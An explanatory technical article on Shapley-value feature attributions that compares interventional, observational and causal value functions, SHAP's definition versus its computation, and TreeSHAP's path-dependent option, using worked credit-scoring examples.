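# Shapley Attributions and Causal Reasoning: Which Value Function to Use, and How Accurate Explanations Can Mislead

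## What a Shapley attribution is and where the value function enters

A Shapley attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It divides the gap between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the model's inputs, giving each input a positive or negative number. The division follows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains when several players cooperate. Many users know the method as SHAP, after a 2017 paper and the software that came with it.

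A model here is any function $f$ that turns a list of numbers into one number, the prediction. A lender's model, for example, might turn facts about an applicant, called features, into a risk score. Capital letters ($X_1$, $X_2$) stand for features as they vary from person to person, and small letters ($x_1$, $x_2$) stand for the values of the person whose prediction needs explaining. A good part of the appeal of Shapley's formula is that it applies in the same way whether the model is one line of arithmetic or a large neural network.

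The Shapley formula requires the model's prediction when only some of the features are known, but most models cannot make a prediction until every input has a value. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for handling the missing features. That rule is the value function, and two reasonable rules can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley attribution, and they trace much of the disagreement between explanations to it.

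### Shapley's game

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the basic set-up. There is a set $N$ of $n$ players, and any group of them is called a coalition. A function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ its worth $v(S)$, the amount available to its members as a group. All the players together have $v(N)$ to share, and the problem is to decide how much each should get.

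Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order. Pay each of them the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group in the room, then average that payment over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is player $i$'s share, and the bracket is the value $i$ adds by joining the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

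Serrano applies the Shapley value to a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth, which happens in a third of all orders, so its share is 1/3. The small parties get 2/15 each.

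Shapley himself argued from axioms, conditions that a fair division ought to meet, and proved that only one division meets them all. Textbooks usually give four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

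(According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the 1953 version has three axioms because Shapley combined efficiency and the dummy condition into one.) Fairness does not justify all the axioms equally. Serrano sees linearity mainly as a mathematical convenience and reports that Young showed in 1985 that it is unnecessary. Young replaced linearity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to coalitions, and derived the same formula.

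All of these axioms are conditions on how to divide the worth once $v$ is given. In a parliament, $v$ is undisputed because one can count the seats, but a predictive model does not come with such a function.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the feature values of one case as the players. The amount divided among them was the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its expected prediction when no feature is known. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with the idea of using Shapley values to explain individual predictions.

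Earlier methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. This fails for a model that computes "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1, when both equal 1. If either input is hidden, the answer is still certainly 1 because the other input settles it. These methods therefore give both inputs a contribution of zero, which must be wrong because the two inputs are the whole reason for the answer.

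Considering every coalition fixes this. With neither input known, and all four combinations equally likely, the expected answer is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1. So whichever input comes first adds 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/8. These contributions sum to 1/4, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the expected answer of 3/4.

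The phrase "all four combinations equally likely" in that calculation already specifies a value function. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over every possible value of the unknown features with equal weight, arguing that this made no prior assumption about which values matter. Their 2009 version instead retrained the classifier on each subset of features and used the retrained classifiers' predictions. Retraining avoids having to invent values for the unknown features, but the explanation then depends on many models when the user wanted an explanation of one. Later work mostly abandoned both rules.

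### Three value functions

Here $x_S$ denotes the person's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes the remaining features, whose values are unknown. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

The interventional value function, which many papers call marginal, is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

We compute it by keeping the applicant's values for the features in $S$, copying the rest from a randomly chosen person in the data, and running the model. We repeat this with new random choices until the average output settles. The copied values stay correlated with one another because they come from one person, but they are independent of the applicant's values.

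The observational value function, or conditional value function, is

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

This is the model's average output among people who match the applicant on the features in $S$. If high earners tend to be older, fixing a high income also raises the ages in the average.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed the causal value function:

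$$v_{\text{cau}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The symbol $do$ comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. It means that something sets the features in $S$ to these values in the world, and the other features then change or stay the same according to a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. In the example of Heskes and colleagues, season affects temperature, so setting the season changes which temperatures to expect, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Observational averages don't capture this difference, because season and temperature are equally informative about each other.

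All three rules give the average prediction when no features are known and $f(x)$ when all of them are known. The total to be shared out is therefore always the same, and the rules can differ only on the coalitions in between. Real features are seldom independent of one another, but Sarpong and Commey note that when they are, the interventional and observational rules agree on those coalitions too.

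The word "interventional" often causes confusion because it refers to setting the model's inputs, not to changing the world they describe. An analyst who types a new number into the missed-payments column and reruns the model has intervened in this sense, even though no applicant's payment history has changed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and the numbers plugged into the algorithm. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, so the intervention reduces to the plain average in $v_{\text{int}}$, and computing it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

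This is why the $do$ symbol also appears in papers that have no causal graph. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses it for the interventional value function. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves "interventional" for samples that follow the causal structure of the data, and *Null importance* (2026) describes causal Shapley values as the ones that use an interventional distribution. Heskes and colleagues chose "causal" because "interventional" already had the narrower meaning. Since neither the word nor the symbol reliably identifies the value function, it is better to check what happens to the features outside $S$ when the features in $S$ are set. The value function is interventional if their distribution stays the same, and causal if they respond through a causal graph.

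### A credit model that ignores missed payments

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, debt ($x_1$) and missed payments ($x_2$), and its risk score simply equals debt:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1.$$

Missed payments are an ignored feature, meaning that changing them never changes the score. Both features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, so people with large debts also tend to have missed payments. The applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$, one standard deviation above the average on each. The applicant's score is 1 and the average score is 0, so the attribution has to divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

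The only coalition that needs working out is the one where missed payments are known and debt is not. The interventional rule draws debt from the overall population, whose average debt is 0. The observational rule draws it from people who have missed as many payments as the applicant. For standardised normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the known value, so the expected debt in this group is $0.8\times 1=0.8$.

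| Known features $S$ | Interventional $v(S)$ | Observational $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| debt | 1 | 1 |
| missed payments | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. The interventional attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

and the observational ones are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

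So one explanation of this score gives debt all the credit and the other gives 40 per cent of it to a number the model never uses. Neither contains an arithmetical mistake. (The causal value function can return either pair, depending on whether missed payments drive debt.)

For this applicant, the ignored feature's 0.4 is exactly half the correlation between debt and missed payments. It would get nothing if the two were unrelated, and the split would approach even as they became interchangeable. Janzing and colleagues work through that limiting case with two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that uses only the first. When both features equal 1, the prediction is 1/2 above its average. The observational rule assigns 1/4 to each feature, while the interventional rule assigns the whole 1/2 to the first.

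A second applicant has average debt, $x_1=0$, but the same record of missed payments, $x_2=1$. The score is 0, which is average, and the interventional attributions are both 0. The observational attributions are −0.4 for debt and +0.4 for missed payments. Someone who learned about the missed payments first would expect a score of 0.8, then lower that expectation to 0 on learning that the debt was average. Observational attributions measure how much learning each fact should change a person's expectation of the model's output, averaged over the possible orders of learning them.

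The dummy axiom does not rule this out, even though missed payments add nothing to the score, because the axiom applies to $v$. In the observational game, adding missed payments to the empty coalition raises its worth from 0 to 0.8, so they are not a dummy player and the axiom does not require their attribution to be zero. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms. *Null importance* makes the general point that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function behind it.

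Symmetry has the same limitation. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and the person has 2 on both. The model treats the features identically, but if 2 is rarer for the first feature, that feature gets the larger attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value accounts for more of the distance from the average, and that the two features are not interchangeable players in the game. Their reply seems right, and it means that Shapley's guarantees apply to the game defined by the value function, not directly to the model.

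### What SHAP defined and what it computed

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, replaced their equal-weight rule with a conditional expectation, which is the observational value function. To make the computation feasible, they then restricted themselves to features that vary independently. Their algorithm picks a random order of the features and a random instance, and builds two artificial inputs. Both inputs take the explained person's values for every feature before feature $i$ in the order and the random instance's values for every feature after it, so they differ only in $i$. The algorithm runs the model on both inputs and averages the difference over many repetitions. It doesn't use correlations between known and unknown features, so when the random instances are whole rows of real data, it computes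 the interventional value function.

The best-known paper in the field, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), has the same gap between definition and computation. It introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. A forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had presented the work as an extension of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. The 2017 paper showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a baseline plus one number for each feature. It also showed that Shapley's formula is the only method of this form with three properties: the baseline and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

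As with Shapley's own theorem, the uniqueness holds only once there is a value function. Lundberg and Lee chose $\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S]$, the observational one. Because this is hard to compute, they offered simplifications: assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional average, and if need be assume also that the model is linear, so that one can replace the unknown features by their means. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature $i$ comes down to

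$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]),$$

its weight times its distance from the average.

In the credit model the weights are 1 and 0, so this shortcut returns 1 and 0, whereas the definition it is meant to approximate returns 0.6 and 0.4. More computing time will not remove the difference, because the shortcut converges to a different quantity. Janzing and colleagues, who consider the shortcut the better definition, noted in 2019 that the SHAP software for tree-based models had by then changed to match it. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also reports that TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for such models, implements the interventional value function.

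Researchers still disagree about which value function is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses conditional expectations and calls this the standard convention, following Lundberg and Lee. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), published four months later, calls the interventional value function the most common one and cites the same 2017 paper. The definition in that paper supports the conditional version, while its approximation supports the interventional one. A report that says only that it used "SHAP values" therefore doesn't tell readers which value function it used, and they need to know this, at least when the features are noticeably correlated.

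### Three meanings of "accurate"

People who call a Shapley attribution accurate can mean different things. The weakest meaning is what Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy", which requires only that the numbers add up to the prediction. In the credit example, 1 and 0 meet this requirement, as do 0.6 and 0.4, and so would −3 and 4. Three stronger meanings matter more.

An attribution can be accurate in the sense that its numbers are the Shapley values for the chosen value function. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed in 2013 that their sampling estimate is correct on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The observational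 value function also needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* points out that this distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. If the approximation is poor, drawing more samples from it makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error from the approximation.

An attribution can also be faithful to the model, meaning that it correctly describes how the model computes its output, regardless of what is true of the world. For the credit model, the attribution of 1 and 0 is faithful. A reader who took 0.6 and 0.4 as a description of the model's workings would wrongly conclude that it uses missed payments. Those numbers do correctly describe how far each fact should move one's expectation of the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance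 measures* (2020) records a running debate over whether crediting a feature the model ignores is a fault.

An explanation can also be true of the world, meaning that it correctly describes whether debt makes people default and whether this applicant would be a safer borrower with less of it. Lundberg and Lee listed "understanding of the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model's output, and a loan officer or applicant reading the explanation is likely to want this understanding. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal only under assumptions authors rarely state. They add that confusing association with causation is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

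All three value functions average $f$, the model's score, and none of them includes whether the applicant actually defaults. Even the causal value function, which uses a graph of how debt and missed payments affect each other, describes how an intervention would change the score. If the lender's model is wrong about who defaults, an attribution can be computed correctly and be entirely faithful to the model, yet still lead the applicant to pay down a debt that had nothing to do with the risk.

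## The case for interventional value functions

Defenders of the interventional value function require only that an attribution be faithful to the model. To find out what an input to the lender's model does, they change its value and observe the output. In their view, it doesn't matter whether any real applicant has the resulting combination of values.

### Changing the inputs and leaving the world alone

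The idea is older than SHAP. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a hypothetical moving company that screens job applicants with a classifier. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, men lift more on average, and the classifier approves 20 per cent of the women. To test whether the classifier uses gender, an analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. Replacing lifting ability with random values instead raises women's hiring by 20 per cent, so the classifier is relying on lifting ability. This distinction matters legally because a company accused of discrimination may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

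Correlations cannot settle the matter. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on census data to predict income, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output was 0.218 with gender and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender, which they measured by randomising the entry, was 0.036 in the first classifier and exactly 0 in the second. (They warn that a classifier without gender can still discriminate through inputs that stand in for it.)

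Randomising one input at a time has the same weakness as hiding one feature at a time. Datta and colleagues examined the census records of 19,537 people, and for more than half of them no single input had any influence on the result. They therefore randomised whole sets of inputs together and used Shapley's formula to divide the effect among the inputs. In their game, the value of a set of features is the change in output when that set is randomised, whereas $v_{\text{int}}$ holds the set fixed and randomises the rest. Both games give the same Shapley values, because every order of the features has a reverse order with equal weight. Their reports on individuals are therefore interventional attributions. One report concerned a man with capital gains of about $14,000 whom the classifier put in the low-income group, although only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 belong there.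 The largest attributions went to his marital status, his position in the household and his education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected.

Janzing and colleagues supplied the causal argument for this practice. They start from a familiar problem in causal inference. Suppose that a hidden factor $Z$ influences three quantities $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and that all three affect an outcome $Y$. People with a high $X_1$ will tend to have unusual values of $X_2$ and $X_3$ as well, so the average outcome among them mixes the effects of all three. Setting $X_1$ by hand removes the link:

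$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_{x_2,x_3}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\;p(x_2,x_3).$$

When we intervene to set $X_1$ to $x_1$, the weights are $p(x_2,x_3)$, whereas they would be $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ if we had only observed $x_1$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ stay correlated with each other because we haven't intervened on them.

This formula holds only if $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$ and $X_3$, and with real debts and real missed payments one seldom knows that. The distinction between true features and entered numbers gets around the difficulty. Let $\tilde X_j$ be the true feature and $X_j$ the entered number. Normally the two are equal, and the causal graph has an arrow from each $\tilde X_j$ to its own $X_j$ and from every $X_j$ to the output. It has no arrow from one input to another. Whatever connects debt with missed payments in people's lives lies upstream, among the $\tilde X_j$. An intervention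 on the inputs in $S$ cuts the arrows that lead into them and leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]=v_{\text{int}}(S).$$

The derivation is sound, but it assumes that an explanation should describe how the entered numbers affect the output. It gives someone who wants to know about the applicant no reason to prefer $v_{\text{int}}$.

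Janzing and colleagues' numerical evidence is weaker. They defined the true contribution of feature $j$ in a linear model as $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ and measured how far each kind of attribution differed from it. They did this 1,000 times with three correlated features, one of which the model ignored, then with ten features, and then on smartphone sensor data. The interventional attributions were closer, but the definition guaranteed this result, because the interventional attribution for a linear model equals that expression exactly, however strongly the features are correlated.

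### Axioms about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar position without causal language. Researchers had been citing Shapley's uniqueness theorem to support methods that gave very different attributions. Because the theorem covers only the game $v$, Sundararajan and Najmi restated the axioms as conditions on the model $f$ and checked which methods met them.

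One of their conditions is that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, then raising it should never lower that feature's attribution. Observational attributions violate this condition for the model $f=100x+y$ in a population where the pairs $(x,y)=(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common. The attribution of $y$ is about +16.1 for the person with $x=1$ and $y=0$, but about −7.9 for the person with $x=1$ and $y=1$, even though the second person's output is higher. This is because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so learning that $y=0$ reveals that $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output. The interventional attributions of $y$ for these two people are −2/3 and +1/3, which increase with $y$ as the condition requires.

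Their claim that observational attributions also violate linearity holds only when the models are explained with different lists of features. In their example, one model depends only on $x$ and another only on $y$. They explain each model with its own feature and the sum of the models with both features, and the attributions do not add up. The attributions do add up if one explains all three models with both features. The mismatch arises because adding an ignored feature to the list changes the attributions of the others. This is still a practical nuisance for models built from many small decision trees, each of which uses only a few features.

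The method that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend is Baseline Shapley. It compares the person with one chosen reference input $x'$, the baseline, and fills in unknown features from there:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The total to divide is now $f(x)-f(x')$. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the dummy, linearity and symmetry conditions for $f$, the condition about raising a feature, and a condition that units don't matter, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The proof, which also needs some minor technical assumptions, turns the attribution problem into one from economics. They shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and the person's values are non-negative, then write the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions. Each function then defines a problem of sharing a cost among customers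 according to their demands, for which Friedman and Moulin had already proved uniqueness.

Even so, the result depends on which conditions one accepts. Integrated gradients, a rival method, follows a straight line from the baseline to the person's values and adds up the model's slopes along the way. It meets the same conditions, except that it satisfies a proportionality condition instead of the one about raising a feature. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$, a baseline of zero and the input $(5,1)$, Baseline Shapley divides the total of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs.

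The theorem also does not specify a baseline, so the user must choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as an advantage. For example, one can explain a loan rejection using a baseline of the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. *Explaining Risks* (2025), which attributes financial risk, uses Baseline Shapley because of the axioms it satisfies. When there is no obvious baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing baselines at random from the data and averaging the resulting attributions, which gives the interventional attribution. Averaging preserves the dummy and linearity conditions. In the credit model, where the score equals debt, missed payments get zero attribution against every baseline and therefore zero on average.

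The random baseline should be a whole row of data. Some methods instead draw each unknown feature separately, a variant that *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls joint-marginal. This changes even the total that the attributions add up to. Suppose two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 1/2 over real rows but 1/4 over separate draws, so the total for a person with two 1s is 1/2 with real rows and 3/4 with separate draws. All interventional methods produce impossible inputs to some extent, but separate draws produce more of them.

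### Credit for ignored features

The main objection to the observational value function is that it gives credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The fitted model gave seven of the measurements zero weight, but all seven still received observational attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them none. In a fairness audit, a lender could remove a forbidden feature from its model, and the auditor could still conclude from the attributions that the model uses it.

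*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) states that a feature the model ignores is always a dummy player in the interventional game. In the observational game, this is guaranteed only if the feature is independent of all the others.

The reply, as in the credit example, is that the dummy axiom applies to the game, and a feature the model ignores is not a dummy in the observational game if it is correlated with features the model uses. *Null importance* makes a similar point that a feature can add no predictive accuracy once all the others are known but still be informative when some are missing, and Shapley's formula averages over both situations. Janzing and colleagues accept that the axiom holds for the game but answer that people care about whether $f$ responds to the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and argue that the axioms have no natural interpretation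 in the observational game.

That last claim is too strong. In the observational game, the dummy axiom means that a fact gets no credit if learning it never changes the expected score. This is a natural condition, but most users have a different one in mind when they hear that an ignored feature is guaranteed a zero.

In the credit example, the applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$, and the score equals debt. If an analyst changes the missed-payments entry to any other number, the score remains 1. If the analyst changes the debt entry to 0, the score drops to 0. The interventional attributions of 1 for debt and 0 for missed payments match both results, but the observational attributions of 0.6 and 0.4 do not.

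Suppose a clerk can see only the missed payments and has to guess the score. Under the observational rule, the clerk guesses 0.8 times the standardised number of missed payments, which gives a mean squared error of 0.36 over many applicants. The interventional rule gives a guess of 0 for everyone, and the error is 1. The interventional zero is therefore wrong as a description of what the clerk can infer about the score from missed payments.

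Defenders of the observational rule might still hope that a user could learn to read its numbers with care, treating a large attribution as a sign that the feature is either used or correlated with something used. But a zero can mislead as well. Give the same applicant a different model:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1-2x_2.$$

This model uses missed payments heavily. (It also lowers the risk score for them, which ought to alarm the lender.) Knowing only the debt, one expects a score of $3-2\times0.8=1.4$. Knowing only the missed payments, one expects $3\times0.8-2=0.4$. The full score is 1 and the average is 0, so the observational attribution of missed payments is

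$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.4-0)+\tfrac12(1-1.4)=0,$$

and debt gets the whole 1. The direct effect of missed payments and the information they carry about debt cancel out. The interventional attributions are 3 and −2.

So under the observational rule, a feature that the model ignores can receive an attribution of 0.4, and a feature that it relies on can receive 0. The interventional rule is therefore the right choice for an auditor who needs to know which inputs a model uses. The reply about the dummy axiom shows that the observational rule is not inconsistent, but the rule's attributions still do not reliably identify those inputs.

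### What the SHAP library computes for trees

Many models that people explain with SHAP are collections of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether debt exceeds some threshold, and each result leads to another test or to a final value, called a leaf. The model adds up the values from all its trees. TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's algorithm for such models, has two options, and only one computes the interventional value function.

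The interventional option fills in unknown features with values from the rows of a background dataset. The path-dependent option needs only the data that the trained trees already store. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent rule: the method follows the person's answer at each question about a known feature, and at each question about an unknown feature it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. The path-dependent option is convenient because the interventional option's running time grows with the size of the background dataset.

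According to SHAP's documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been "auto", which uses the interventional option if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. A user who passes in only the model therefore gets path-dependent values. Before version 0.47, the default was interventional. Shapiq, a separate library, defaults to the path-dependent option. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tree packages XGBoost and LightGBM use it too.

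The problem with the path-dependent rule is that its result depends on the order in which a tree splits on the features. Liu and colleagues prove this with two features that are each either low or high. Both are low in 20 per cent of cases, both are high in 60 per cent, and each mixed combination occurs in 10 per cent. The model predicts 10 when the features match and −5 when they differ. Tree A splits on the first feature and then the second, and tree B splits in the opposite order, but both make the same prediction for every input. In the case to be explained, both features are low.

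| Known features | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| first | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| second | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Attribution of the first feature** | **4.25** | **−1.25** | **1.5** |

The same feature of the same case counts strongly in favour of a high prediction with one tree and against it with the other. The second row of the table shows why. If the first feature is known to be low, the path-dependent rule follows tree A's "low" branch, where two thirds of the training examples have a low second feature. The average there is $\tfrac23\times10-\tfrac13\times5=5$, which is the observational average. Tree B splits first on the unknown second feature, so the rule gives 30 per cent of the weight to the low branch and 70 per cent to the high one. The result is $0.3\times10-0.7\times5=-0.5$,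 which is the interventional average. In a two-feature tree like these, the rule therefore takes account of the correlation only when the known feature comes first. More data does not help, since the attribution with tree A converges to 4.25.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives a pair of trees that compute the same function and score almost equally on the usual training criteria, so training could produce either one. For at least 27 per cent of the data, path-dependent values rank the two features in one order for the first tree and in the opposite order for the second, while the interventional values are the same for both trees. Its authors, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, point out that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent values, the factor listed first could depend on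 which of two nearly tied trees training produced.

A path-dependent attribution can also give credit to a feature that does not affect the model's output. In a simplified version of the credit example, debt and missed payments are each high or low with equal probability, and they agree in 90 per cent of cases. The score is 1 for high debt and 0 for low debt. For an applicant who is high on both, a tree that splits only on debt gives attributions of 0.5 for debt and 0 for missed payments. A tree that splits first on missed payments, and then on debt in both branches, produces the same scores but attributions of 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary training would not choose the second tree here, because debt alone predicts the score perfectly, but such splits are harder to rule out in a large collection of trees fitted to noisy data.

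The choice between path-dependent and interventional calculations matters more for some datasets than for others. Liu and colleagues compared the two on 35 regression datasets, measuring the average size of each feature's separate effect. In a model of Californian house prices, the path-dependent figure for latitude was 43 per cent too low. In a model of baseball results, the figure for the most important feature was off by only 3 per cent. The two calculations always give the same result for trees with a single split.

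Users who want interventional values from SHAP should therefore supply background data and check how much of it the software uses. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, but Liu and colleagues found that the interventional option used at most 100. Since version 0.52.0 (May 2026), the library has logged a message when it reduces the background data to a smaller sample, according to SHAP's *Release notes*.

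## The case for observational value functions

The interventional rule fills in unknown features from a background row, so it combines one person's values with another's and may describe a person who could not exist. Supporters of the observational rule object that the explanation of a real applicant then depends on how the model treats imaginary ones. They also argue from probability theory that if a model's output is a prediction, only the observational rule gives the right prediction for someone who knows just some of the features. However, the observational rule needs conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate.

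### Impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. To explain the model's prediction for a pregnant woman, the interventional rule at some point holds pregnancy fixed and draws sex from the whole population, so about half of the resulting inputs are pregnant men. These are impossible inputs, combinations of values that do not occur in the data. Many papers call them off-manifold, because the real data can be pictured as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all combinations. The training data contained no pregnant men, so training did not push the model's output for them towards a sensible value.

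Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, generalize the argument. If a relation between the features always holds in the data, many different formulas give the same output for every real case. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since $x_1-x_2$ is always zero, the three models below agree on every real case. The table gives the attributions of the first and second features when both equal 1.

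| Model | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The large numbers in the last row come entirely from two impossible inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which nobody in the data has. With only the first feature known, the interventional rule averages the outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 11 and 1, and gets 6. With only the second known, it averages the outputs for $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which are −10 and 1, and gets −4.5.

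A defender of the interventional rule can reply that the model's behaviour on such inputs is part of what it computes. The third model produces extreme outputs when its two entries disagree. A typing error or a change in the population could cause such a disagreement, so whoever maintains the model would want to know about this behaviour. Observational attributions cannot reveal it. This reply is correct, but it matters less for models learned from data, because their outputs far from the data are largely arbitrary results of the learning algorithm.

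Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. It creates the same kind of mixed inputs, though it isn't a Shapley attribution. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of these five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and a neural network both ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same weight, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features correctly on the same data, and all three models did so when no features were correlated. So the error requires a flexible model that has to extrapolate, as well as correlation and shuffling.

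A smaller simulation shows how the forest goes wrong. The outcome was the first feature plus noise. The second feature had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the relevant leaf. Hardly any examples combine a high first value with a low second value, so the examples in a leaf covering this corner must come from regions where both values are high or both are low. The mix varies from tree to tree, and the forest's output in the corner also depends on the second feature. Neural networks had a different problem. When 100 of them were trained on data of the same kind, their predictions disagreed more the farther the inputs were from the training data.

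The same thing can happen with real data. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the model fixed, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) still treats extrapolation as a basic flaw of unrestricted shuffling and proposes replacements that reduce or remove it.

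An interventional attribution that gives the second feature some credit is faithful to the forest, because the forest's output does change with that feature. But the attribution partly reflects the forest's behavior on inputs it will almost never receive. Someone can also build a model that looks harmless on impossible inputs but treats real people unfairly. However, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports that even exact observational attributions can be manipulated.

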